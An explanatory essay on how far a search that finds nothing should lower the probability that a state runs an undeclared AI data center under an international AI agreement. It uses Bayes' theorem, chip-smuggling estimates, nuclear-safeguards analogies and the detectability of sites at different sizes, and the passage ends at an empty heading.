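# How much a failed search should lower the probability of a hidden AI data center

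## What a search that finds nothing can show

Researchers and campaign groups have drafted several international agreements that would limit the development of advanced AI. Most of the drafts rely on monitoring hardware, because the most capable systems need thousands of specialized chips housed in data centers. Each party would report its data centers so that others could check what runs inside them. An undeclared data center is a site whose AI chips exceed the agreement's size threshold but whose owner has not reported it.

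The size of such a site depends on the text of the agreement. Size is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. One draft agreement, used in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026), requires registration of any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, the capacity of two ordinary AI servers. A much larger site, with 10,000 H100-equivalents, draws roughly 10 megawatts, about as much as 8,000 American homes.

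An agreement has to deal with hidden data centers because rivals will sign only what they can check. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that a state which holds back alone could end up at a strategic disadvantage. They divide verification into two tasks, checking that declared computing follows the rules and checking that no undeclared computing is going on. The International Atomic Energy Agency has the same two tasks for nuclear activities. It must verify that states' declarations are both correct and complete, so that there is "credible assurance" that nobody has diverted declared material and that no undeclared activities exist (IAEA, 2013). The agency began looking for undeclared activities in earnest only after 1991, when Iraq's clandestine weapons program came to light. For AI, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026)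 warns that if nobody can find hidden facilities, inspectors are watching only the computing that its owners choose to show them.

The verifier, meaning whoever does the searching, could be an international inspectorate, a rival state's intelligence services, or both. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe ten methods, of which these bear most directly on hidden sites:

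- Satellite images, visible and infrared, can show waste heat or cooling equipment that does not fit the building.
- Power records can show a large load that stays level day and night, when most businesses go quiet in the evening.
- Chip sales, customs and bank records show how much hardware reached a country, for comparison with what it declares.
- Informants, whether staff, contractors or neighbors, can report what no sensor picks up.
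- Inspectors can enter a building and count the chips.

Inspectors need the state's permission to enter. A rival can use satellites without it, but usually needs a cooperative utility or a spy to get good power data. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the factory onward to relying on the detection of secret data centers, partly because they expect detection to be difficult. But tracking new chips doesn't help find those that disappeared before tracking began. Someone still has to search for those, and most of these searches will find nothing.

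### From a null result to a probability

A null result means that someone searched and found nothing. To estimate the probability of a hidden site afterward, analysts need two numbers. The prior, p, is the probability that a hidden site exists, estimated before the search from evidence such as unexplained chip purchases. The detection probability, d, which statisticians also call sensitivity, is the chance that the search finds a site if one exists. Analysts can estimate it by testing the search on known sites. The miss probability, 1 − d, is the chance that the search misses a site that exists.

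If the prior is 10% and the detection probability is 60%, then out of 1,000 states in the same position, 100 have a hidden site. The search finds the site in 60 of those states and misses it in 40. The other 900 have no hidden site, and if the search never raises a false alarm, it finds nothing in any of them. That makes 940 null results, 40 of them from states with a hidden site. The posterior, which is the probability that a hidden site exists given the search result, is therefore 40 out of 940, or about 4.3%.

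The same steps work for any p and d. A null result can come about in two ways: a site exists and the search misses it, with probability p(1 − d), or no site exists, with probability 1 − p. The two add up to 1 − pd. The posterior is the part of that total in which a site exists:

posterior = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, applied to the case of finding nothing.

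Many analysts prefer to work in odds, because the sum becomes a single multiplication. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Evidence changes odds through the likelihood ratio: how probable the result is if a hidden site exists, divided by how probable it is if none does. For a null result the top of that fraction is 1 − d. The bottom is 1 as long as there are no false alarms. So:

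posterior odds = prior odds × (1 − d)

In the example, the odds change from 1 to 9 to 0.4 to 9, which is again a probability of 4.3%. If the search sometimes flags sites with no hidden data center, the denominator (the chance of finding nothing when there is nothing to find) drops below 1, and the null result lowers the probability slightly less.

| Prior | d = 20% | d = 60% | d = 90% | d = 99% |
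|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 8.2% | 4.3% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 44% | 29% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

Finding nothing in a moderately effective search lowers suspicion less than people tend to expect. If a search has a 60% chance of detecting a hidden data center that exists, finding nothing lowers a 10% probability to about 4%. Lowering it from 10% to 1% takes a detection probability of about 91%, and a verifier who starts at 50% needs about 99% to reach 1%.

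### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" turns up in archaeology, medicine, criminology and arms control. Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, used it at a NATO press conference on June 6, 2002, some months before UN weapons inspectors returned to Iraq. In *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, the philosopher Christopher Stephens (2011) cited Rumsfeld's remark and used Bayes' theorem to show that the saying is false under quite weak conditions. The searcher must not already be certain whether the thing exists, must actually look, and must be more likely to find the evidence if it exists than if it doesn't.

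The formula for a null result leads to the same conclusion. A failed search lowers the probability of a hidden data center by pd(1 − p) / (1 − pd), where p is the prior probability that it exists and d is the chance that the search would find it if it does. Unless the prior is 0 or 1, this drop is zero only when d is zero, so any search with some chance of success lowers the probability at least slightly when it finds nothing.

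d is zero if nobody looks, or if the search looks for a sign that would be missing even if the data center existed. Stephens gives the example of a cabin in the snow. A lack of bear tracks around it normally suggests that there is no bear, but not if a friend staying there likes to cover up bear tracks. Similarly, a data center's owner could avoid the need for rooftop cooling equipment by piping all the waste heat into a deep lake. Satellite images that could reveal the site only by that equipment would then look the same whether or not the site was there.

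An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Absence of Evidence Is Not Evidence of Absence as a Limit*, defends the saying as a limiting case, in which the update shrinks toward zero as the chance of detection does. Some real searches come close to that limit. The research group Epoch AI maps large data centers from permits, company documents and satellite images, and by Koopmanschap and Barten's account it has located the facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI concedes, in a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that some sites are too obscure to appear in news, rumors or existing databases. If the chance of detecting a hidden site were also 15%, which is surely generous when the owner is trying to hide it, the site's absence from the map would lower a 10% prior only to 8.6%.

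Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, accepts that finding nothing is always some evidence of absence, but raises a more serious difficulty about how much. Suppose an expedition digs for the fossil of an intermediate species and doesn't find one. How much that counts against the species having existed depends on the chance of missing the fossil, which depends on where the animal lived, how often its remains fossilized and whether the team dug in the right place. Scientists will guess differently about all of these, so they can agree on the direction of the evidence and still have no way to choose between "it never existed" and "we have not looked nearly hard enough". Finding a fossil avoids this disagreement because it shows that the species existed.

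Two analysts could have the same disagreement about a hidden data center. Suppose both start with a 10% probability that it exists, and both know that the satellites found nothing. One puts the detection probability at 90% and ends at 1.1%. The other thinks the opponent is good at disguise, puts it at 20%, and ends at 8.2%. Both calculations are correct. Strevens concludes that such a null result is only subjective evidence, not the sort that science should officially rely on. That standard is probably too strict for a government, which has to decide whether to stay in an agreement even when the only evidence is subjective. Verifiers also have an advantage over fossil hunters because they can test a search on data centers whose locations they know, although an owner hiding a data center will build it differently.

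### One building, one size, one country

"The inspectors found nothing" can stand behind three different claims:

1. This building is clean.
2. This state has no hidden site above size S.
3. This state has no hidden site at all.

People slide from one to another easily, and the formula applies to all three. The detection probability is what changes, and it changes enormously.

In a single building, the chance that inspectors will find a data center if one is there can be very high. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents takes up roughly 2,000 square meters, and inspectors with full access are unlikely to miss it. Small installations are easier to miss because they can be behind a locked door or a false wall. Parshall assumes in his main calculations that inspectors always find a data center if it is there, but he also tries success rates of 75% and 50%. If the probability that a building contains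 a data center is 10% before the search, finding nothing lowers it to about 0.6% at a 95% success rate. At a 50% success rate, the probability falls only to 5.3%, so the inspectors should probably search again.

Finding nothing in one building is weak evidence that the whole country has no hidden data center. If a country has one hidden site, equally likely to be in any of 1,000 buildings, a perfect inspection of one building has a 0.1% chance of detecting it. How much a verifier can conclude about the whole country therefore depends on how many places could hold the site, which depends on the site's size.

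Parshall's figures for the United States show that the same failed search is much weaker evidence against a small hidden site than against a large one. He assumes that the owner hides the chips behind the electricity meter of a business that uses at least five times as much power as the chips, so that the extra load does not stand out. Fewer than a thousand American sites are big enough to mask 2,048 chips in this way. Inspectors who visited 329 of them a year would have a 95% chance of finding the hidden one within two years, so finding nothing would lower a 10% prior to 0.6%. That is decent support for the claim that there is no hidden site of 2,048 chips or more. About 235,000 places could mask a single site with 16 chips. The same two years of inspections, about 660 visits, would have a 0.3% chance of finding it, so finding nothing would lower a 10% prior only to 9.97%.

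Remote searches also become less effective as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that sites with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents are mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite, if nobody is trying to conceal them. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter container with nothing distinctive on the outside. As S falls, each site gives off less to detect and there are more places to search, so d falls toward zero. Inspectors can therefore hardly ever support the claim that a state has no hidden site at all.

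Concealment can make large sites hard to find too. Koopmanschap and Barten write that sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents "cannot be ruled out" if the owner is actively hiding them. Taken literally, this is true of almost any search, because finding nothing brings the probability to zero only if the detection probability d is exactly one. The parties to an agreement need to know how far below one d is, and there is no good public figure for well-hidden sites of that size. Nuclear safeguards have had a similar gap. Inspectors have long estimated their chance of catching a diversion at a declared facility, but they avoided doing so for undeclared facilities because they thought it impossible. *How Much is Enough?*, a study from the European Commission's research center, applies search theory to undeclared nuclear activities and treats the right balance of effort between undeclared and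 declared activities as still unsettled.

A single small site is not much use, which partly offsets the difficulty of finding small sites. Parshall estimates that a training run of 10^26 operations, spread over 16-chip sites and finished within two years, would need about 130 of them. Inspectors would have to find only one, and fewer than 3,000 randomly chosen inspections a year would do that with 95% probability, again assuming that every visit finds what is there. So a verifier who could never certify that a country has no hidden chips might still certify that it has no hidden network large enough for a run of that size. The number of inspections depends heavily on the size of run the agreement prohibits. A run of 10^25 operations needs only 13 such sites, so the same chance of finding one would require about 24,000 inspections a year, not far short of the 30,000 or so that the US workplace-safety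 agency carries out across the whole economy.

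## Setting the starting probability

Someone has to choose the prior that goes into the formula for a null result. A minister who asks how likely a rival is to have a hidden data center probably expects a single figure, such as 10%, but that figure could refer to a locked room with 16 chips or a complex with 100,000. Small sites are much harder to find, so no single detection probability fits both.

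Analysts can avoid the problem by spreading the prior over sizes. The table does this for an imaginary state, with invented numbers.

| Largest hidden site (H100-equivalents) | Prior | Chance that the search finds it | Probability after a null result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | – | 88.1% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8% | 2% | 8.1% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 4% | 20% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 2% | 80% | 0.4% |
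| Over 100,000 | 1% | 95% | 0.05% |

The last column is each prior multiplied by the chance that the search misses a site of that size, then divided by the sum of these products, 0.965. The 85% for "none" is multiplied by 1, because there is no site to miss. The chance of a hidden site of any size falls only from 15% to about 12%, but the chance of a site above 10,000 H100-equivalents falls from 3% to less than 0.5%. The chance of a very small site rises slightly, because larger sites are now less likely and the total must still be 100%.

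A prior of this kind also stays useful if negotiators move the threshold. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four set numerical limits, and the largest training run they would allow ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Analysts can add up the rows above whatever size matters under an agreement. They also have to consider how a state would divide its chips among sites, because most of the available evidence is about the total number of chips.

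### Counting the chips

Few companies can make the advanced chips a hidden data center would need, so outsiders can estimate how many exist. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Epoch AI assigns 1.12 million of the rest to China. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller firms or unidentified owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

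Most of those chips are probably in ordinary places. A university or a small cloud company can own a few hundred without appearing in any database. But a chip with a known owner can still end up in a secret site, because a chip's location can be unknown even when its buyer is known. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is a possible example. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia could catalog only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. A government could also take chips from its own companies, so a million may be too low an upper bound.

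A 1% error in the production total is about 200,000 chips, enough to fill 20 sites of 10,000. Chip accounting therefore can't show that a state has no site of that size, but it can help limit the prior for the largest sites. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so a million in one place would need about 1.3 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A single hidden site of a million chips therefore deserves very little weight. This power constraint will loosen over time, because computing per watt is growing by about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, the same computing would need a quarter of the power after three years.

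Tracking new chips from the factory onward would at least keep the number of unaccounted-for chips from growing. The verifier could then estimate that number once, but any error in the estimate would persist for years.

### Smuggled chips

The strongest evidence that chips can disappear in large numbers comes from smuggling into China. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips there since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

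Epoch AI reached this range by estimating the trade from both ends. At the export end, it listed the diversions that prosecutors and journalists have alleged, which come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nine-tenths of that comes from the gap at Megaspeed and from a US indictment that accuses employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. Epoch AI then lowered the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and raised it for unnoticed smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000.

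At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells in a year, using figures from press investigations, and added an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. That gave a median of 700,000. The final range averages the two simulations, with more weight on the export end. Epoch AI acknowledges that averaging narrows the range and raises the median.

The allowance for unnoticed smuggling is the largest source of uncertainty on the export side. Epoch AI's median guess is that investigators have noticed about 25% of the trade, partly because detection rates are about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It gives a range of 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote. Dividing 282,000 by 80% gives about 350,000, and dividing by 10% gives 2.8 million. A prior that relies on smuggling evidence therefore already includes a guess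 about how much of the smuggling investigators noticed.

An earlier estimate, from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), covered 2024 alone. Its report *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) put the number of smuggled chips between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS simulated two smuggling routes: shell companies that buy small batches from resellers, and cloud companies that buy in bulk and ship part of the hardware on. As a rough check, it also found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s.

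Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 is 169,000 chips, close to the figure from CNAS. The two estimates are not independent, because Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS, including the range for how many chips a dealer sells. If CNAS misjudged the market, both estimates are probably wrong in the same direction.

C4ADS (2026), a research nonprofit, searched trade data and Chinese government records for individual transactions. It found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought for $1.7 million. The shipments are worth about half a percent as much as the hardware in the Supermicro indictment. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly and says its findings almost certainly understate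 the true volume. Such a small total does little to help choose between the low and high ends of Epoch AI's range.

None of these figures is a count of chips in hidden data centers. Selling the banned chips is legal within China, so their owners may be hiding them only from the United States. If China signed an agreement, it could declare all of these chips on the first day.

Much of the trade also seems to be in small lots. Dealers told reporters about orders of 200 or 300 chips, and occasionally 2,000. TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China* relays Bloomberg's reporting on plans for a site in Xinjiang with 115,000 Nvidia chips. Bloomberg's sources believed there were banned chips in China but knew of no network that could bring 100,000 of them to one place. The Supermicro case comes close to that number, with an estimated 80,000 chips sent to one front company. The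 smuggling evidence supports giving most of the weight to small and medium sites and some to a large one.

The smuggling cases are also evidence about only one country. An American company could legally buy the chips for a secret data center, and customs investigators would not notice. The lack of smuggling cases in the United States is therefore no reason to give it a lower starting probability.

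### What a state could hide, and whether it would try

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development together. In a supplement on covert projects, the group assumes that China starts diverting chips one year before the deal, and that China carries out the diversion, and the United States the plan's policies, competently. Under these assumptions, the group gives an 80% range of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of the world's AI computing that China could obtain without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

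The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the range corresponds to roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million of them. The same shares of the 20.2 million chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count would be about 20,000 to 280,000. Even the top of the range, about 1.4%, is below the 3% that Epoch AI thinks smugglers have already moved. Both figures could be right if the United States locates many smuggled chips before or during the deal, which suggests that the estimate depends heavily on competent American enforcement.

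Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says the plan's supporters expect to track down 98.5% of existing chips, and it treats the other 1.5% as the most that a cheating state could hide. In a summary of an interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI computing is in large data centers that states could declare. That figure describes where the chips are now, and a state that meant to cheat might move some of them.

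All of these figures measure what a state could hide. They are not the probability that it hides anything, and a reader who sees "1.4%" next to the words "covert project" could easily confuse the two. The prior combines them:

P(hidden capacity above S) = P(the state tries) × P(it obtains more than S, if it tries)

The AI Futures Project estimates that a state that tries to hide computing would hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's total, with an 80% range. Such a range normally leaves a 10% chance on each side, so a state that tries has a 90% chance of hiding more than 0.1% and a 10% chance of hiding more than 1.4%. If there is a 20% chance that it tries, the prior is 18% for hiding more than 0.1% and 2% for hiding more than 1.4%. If the chance that it tries is only 5%, these priors fall to 4.5% and 0.5%.

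The chance that a state will attempt a covert project is much harder to estimate. The group argues that an attempt would not be worthwhile because it would have less than a 10% chance of making fast enough progress undetected. One of its members adds, in the discussion headed *introduction for and reactions to plan a*, that the project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power the leading labs had before the deal. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog disagreed, writing that China might sign the agreement and run a covert project even with poor odds, because slowing America could be a goal in itself.

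People who expect little cheating also argue that governments frightened enough to sign such an agreement would be too frightened to break it. A critic replies that a fearful government would negotiate a lower limit and still gain an advantage by going slightly over it. The critic is probably right, because whether fear deters cheating depends on how dangerous the next step beyond the limit looks, and a low limit makes that step look safer.

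Practical obstacles should also lower the prior somewhat. In a discussion of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) proposed agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, one participant points out that few people know how to build frontier AI and that many of them would be under social pressure not to help. The risk of getting caught should also deter some states, so a good search can lower the prior even before it produces any results.

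### Learning from past violations

Another way to estimate how likely a state is to try to hide a data center is to count how often states have broken similar agreements. Nuclear safeguards have the longest record. By the end of 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency's governing board had formally found six states in breach of their safeguards agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. About 190 states have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the base rate seems to be about 3%.

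That figure depends heavily on which states go into the denominator. Most of the 190 never had the industry to attempt a bomb, and including them makes cheating look rare. Counting only the 30 or so countries with nuclear power stations would reduce the base rate to zero, because none of the six was running a commercial nuclear power station when the board first made its finding. Even then, the true rate could be well above zero, since a rate of almost 10% would produce no cases among 30 countries about one time in 20.

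The rate also depends on what counts as a violation. South Korea, which does have nuclear power stations, disclosed in 2004 that its scientists had enriched a small amount of uranium in undeclared experiments, but the board did not formally find it in breach. Counting South Korea would raise the rate from zero out of 30 to one out of 30, or 3%, although laboratory experiments fall far short of a weapons program.

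An AI agreement would raise the same difficulties. If analysts count every signatory, the denominator includes dozens of countries that could never fill a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but excluding those countries may leave fewer than ten cases. Analysts also have no past AI agreements to draw on.

In *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, Listner, Canty and colleagues consider estimating the miss probability from history, by dividing the number of undetected violations by the number of all violations. They acknowledge that there are few cases to work with. Another difficulty is that analysts can count an undetected violation only after someone has discovered it by other means.

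Some violations take a very long time to discover. The Soviet Union helped write the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons program. Western governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. An analyst who calculated a base rate in 1985 would have left out what was probably the largest violation.

Correcting for missed cases requires another guess, about what share of violations are found. If inspectors and intelligence services find half of all nuclear violations, the six known cases imply 12, which is about 6% of the treaty's members. If they find a quarter, the rate is nearly 13%. But these rates count any member that cheated at any time in more than 50 years. The prior for a search this year should count only programs running this year, which lowers the estimate. Base rates are still useful because they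 make extreme answers hard to defend. They suggest that a typical member of a treaty is unlikely to be cheating at any given moment, but that cheating is common enough to plan for.

### Should every state start with the same prior?

The member states of an international inspectorate will also want to know why their own starting probability is higher than another state's. Listner and colleagues found no way around this problem when they applied Bayes' theorem to secret nuclear facilities. They write that a method that did not discriminate would have to give every state the same prior, "although this hardly reflects reality", and they leave open where the priors should come from.

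One argument for giving every state the same prior is fairness. A state with a higher prior would face more inspections than a neighbor that behaves the same way, and the intelligence behind that prior would often come from its rivals. Another is that analysts can be badly wrong about a state they distrust, as American officials were about Iraq in 2003. A shared prior also prevents anyone from hiding an accusation in the calculation.

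The argument against equal priors is that they produce implausible results. Giving 190 countries a 5% prior each implies that nine or ten of them have hidden data centers, and that a country with no large computing industry is as likely to have one as China or the United States. Inspectors who used these priors would spend most of their budget in countries with nothing to hide. They would also treat a country with 100,000 unexplained chips the same as one with none.

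Listner and colleagues aim for what they call differentiation without discrimination, and their method suggests a compromise. They break each possible route to weapons material into processes and grade each process from 0 to 3 for technical difficulty, time and cost, where 0 is the most attractive. They use the same procedure for every state, but the results depend on the state's circumstances. For example, a country without an enrichment plant can't misuse one, though it could still build one in secret.

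An AI inspectorate could similarly assume that every state is equally likely to try to build a hidden data center, and estimate each state's chance of obtaining a given number of chips from its unexplained imports and available power. A state that could not obtain 10,000 chips would then have a prior near zero for a site of that size, without anyone having to judge its intentions.

Giving every state the same prior would leave out relevant information. A state that has cheated before, or is openly preparing for war, is probably more likely to try to hide a data center. A national government deciding whether to stay in the agreement would be foolish to ignore that. An inspectorate has more reason to ignore it, because it depends on the consent of the states it inspects, so the two could reasonably use different priors.

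### From 1% to 50%

Evidence on chips limits how large a hidden project could be, but evidence on motives is a much weaker guide to whether one exists. Careful analysts could therefore still disagree widely about the probability that a particular state has one. The table shows how their probabilities would change after a search that finds nothing, if they all agree that it had an 80% chance of finding a site of the size in question and would produce no false alarms.

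| Prior | Posterior | Posterior as "1 in ..." |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 496 |
| 5% | 1.0% | 96 |
| 10% | 2.2% | 46 |
| 20% | 4.8% | 21 |
| 50% | 16.7% | 6 |

The failed search divides everyone's odds by five, so people who started with different probabilities will still disagree afterward. Someone who started at 50% drops to about 16.7%, and someone who started at 1% drops to about 0.2%. The gap between them shrinks from 49 percentage points to about 16.5, but the first person's odds are still 99 times the second's.

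Whether the analysts' disagreement matters depends on what they have to decide. Suppose their government would leave the agreement if the chance of a hidden site was above 5%. After this search, analysts who started at 20% or below would advise it to stay, while the one who started at 50% would advise it to leave. If the search had a 99% chance of finding a site that existed, the analyst who started at 50% would end at about 1% and also advise staying. A verifier can therefore get analysts with different priors to agree on a decision if it can show that the search was good enough.

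## Estimating the chance that a search would have found the site

To show that a search was good enough, a verifier has to estimate its detection probability, and small differences matter most when that probability is high. A search that finds nothing multiplies the odds of a hidden site by the probability that the search would have missed one. Raising the detection probability from 98% to 99% halves that miss probability and therefore the remaining odds, just as raising it from zero to 50% does.

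For most detectors, people estimate the chance of detection by running tests. An airport can send 100 dummy weapons through its scanners and count how many the staff catch. A verifier has no set of secret data centers to test its search on, and most of the sites it can use are ones their owners announced in press releases.

### Four methods from nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty with secret enrichment plants. A plant could be anywhere in a country, and nobody can say in advance which clue would reveal it. But without some estimate of the probability that a search would miss a plant, an inspectorate can't justify how it splits its budget between declared and undeclared plants. At an IAEA symposium in October 2014, Listner and colleagues proposed four ways to estimate this probability.

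The simplest method is to borrow a figure from inspections of declared plants, where inspectors who use every available measure can reduce the chance of missing a diversion to 10%. The method assumes that a full effort to find undeclared plants also misses 10% of the time, and that using only half the measures halves the detection probability, from 90% to 45%.

Listner and colleagues concede that these figures are practically impossible to validate. The analogy is also poor, because inspectors at a declared plant know where the material is and how much of it there should be, while someone searching a whole country for a data center knows neither where it is nor whether it exists. The scaling is doubtful too, since two equally good and independent measures that together detect 90% of violations must each detect about 68%, not 45%.

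The Bayesian method starts from the IAEA's catalog of the traces that each step toward a nuclear weapon tends to leave. Experts estimate how likely each trace is to appear if the activity is going on and if it isn't. Analysts then use Bayes' theorem to turn any combination of traces into a probability that the activity is going on, and they raise an alarm when that probability passes a threshold. The miss probability is the chance that a real site produces a combination of traces too weak to trigger the alarm.

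With invented numbers for a data center, the inputs might look like this:

| Clue | Chance if a site exists | Chance if none exists |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling equipment too large for the building | 70% | 5% |
| Large electrical load, level day and night | 60% | 10% |
| Report from an informant | 20% | 1% |

Suppose the prior is 10%, the clues are independent and the alarm threshold is 50%. Any two clues, but no single clue, then raise the probability above the threshold. The detection probability is therefore the chance that at least two clues appear if a site exists, which is 51%. With a prior of 1%, only the informant's report together with the cooling equipment is enough, so the detection probability falls to 14%, the chance of getting both if a site exists.

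So in this method the detection probability depends on the prior, even when the satellites and informants stay the same. Listner and colleagues leave that prior open. An inspectorate could avoid this dependence by fixing the alarm rule in advance, for example by raising an alarm at any two clues, but it would still rely on experts to estimate how often a hidden site leaves each clue.

Counting past successes and failures doesn't require such guesses, but there are few nuclear cases, and nobody can count violations that are still secret. Electricity companies have sometimes accounted for undetected theft because they can measure how much power is missing before they know who is taking it.

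Parshall reports that illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s. He estimates that they had about 4,000 sites, each drawing about as much power as a 16-chip data center. The utility, BC Hydro, looked for places where more power entered the network than its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. Some growers may have quit before anyone found them, so that figure isn't quite a detection probability. The method also reveals only stolen power, so it would miss a hidden data center that pays its electricity bill. For AI, the closest thing to a known total is the number of chips that manufacturers have delivered.

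Listner and colleagues' process method follows the information through an intelligence service instead. The work has five stages: planning, collecting, processing, analyzing and passing on the results. Evidence of a site can get lost at any of them. If β₁ to β₅ are the chances of losing it at each stage, and the stages fail independently, then:

total miss probability = 1 − (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)(1 − β₃)(1 − β₄)(1 − β₅)

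When the errors are small, the total error is close to their sum. With a 10% error at every stage, the total is 41%, which is probably higher than most managers of such a service would guess. Analysts can also use the method to find where improvement would help most. If collection fails 40% of the time and each other stage fails 5% of the time, the total is 51%. Halving the collection error lowers the total to 35%, while eliminating the errors at all the other stages lowers it only to 40%.

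The weakness is that the verifier now has to estimate five error rates instead of one. An agency can probably give its analysts old files to review and measure how often they overlook a clue. The collection error is much harder to estimate because it depends on whether a satellite or an informant would have picked up anything, which is most of what the verifier wanted to know.

### What searchers can see at each size

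For AI sites, the collection error depends mainly on size. Nearly all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat, so most of the visible evidence is cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this evidence decreases as sites get smaller. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* covers the largest sites in more detail. The table draws on both sources and assumes that the owner is not hiding anything.

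| H100-equivalents | Power | Seen from above | Seen in utility records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Very large halls with cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and usually a substation | A load that few other customers match |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a building of only 2,000 square meters | A visible load, but similar to a paper mill's or a crypto mine's |
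| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Similar to a large hospital or a cold store |
| 100 | About 100 kW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units | Similar to many mid-size businesses |

The chance of detection drops most between 10,000 and 1,000 H100-equivalents. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, and in the United States they are usually found on very large buildings. They are present at 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters, compared with only 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is a good reason to look closer. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has no cooling towers and nothing else unusual on its roof.

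Koopmanschap and Barten trust satellites to find data centers as small as about 10 megawatts. FAS is more cautious and concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings or city blocks without the usual equipment outside. Scher and Thiergart warn that data centers may be hard to distinguish from other industrial buildings in satellite images, and that AI data centers probably can't be distinguished from ordinary ones.

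Koopmanschap and Barten disagree more sharply with Parshall about electricity. They find nothing distinctive about a steady load of 100 kilowatts, while he argues that even a 16-chip site, which draws about 26 kilowatts with its cooling, is easy to find if it has its own meter. He considers how steady the load is as well as its size. A typical business averages about half its peak load, while a data center running around the clock stays close to its peak. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six averaged more than 90% of their peak in a typical month.

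Searchers may not need the customer's meter. Parshall calculates that when a 16-chip site switches on, the load on the line that feeds its neighborhood jumps by 26 kilowatts. During the day, ordinary equipment causes jumps of 30 to 53 kilowatts, which can mask the site's. At night, the site's jump is seven or eight times the background noise.

Parshall is probably right that the signal is there, but his method depends on trustworthy measurements from the grid. A government can usually trust those measurements when it is looking for a rogue company on its own territory, but not when it is looking for a rival's secret project, because the rival could withhold or falsify the records. The same power analysis might have a detection probability close to one in the first situation and close to zero in the second.

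Concealment lowers every estimate of the chance of detection. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they give no probability for any size. They consider it fairly straightforward to generate power off the grid at any scale. An owner can also build underground. Seismic sensors might pick up the vibration of the cooling machinery, but only from nearby, so they help to check a suspected site rather than to find a new one.

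The larger a data center is, the harder it is to hide its power use within that of a larger electricity user. Parshall estimates that 20,000 H100s would draw an average of 32 megawatts. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use enough power to mask that, and all are in heavily documented industries such as oil refining and steel. If the verifier could visit all fifty, this disguise would be a poor choice. But those visits would not find a remote data center that generates its own power.

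Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent, so a site missed in one may still show up in the other. That seems reasonable when nobody is hiding anything, but an owner who disguises the cooling will probably try to hide the power use as well.

### What a perfect test score proves

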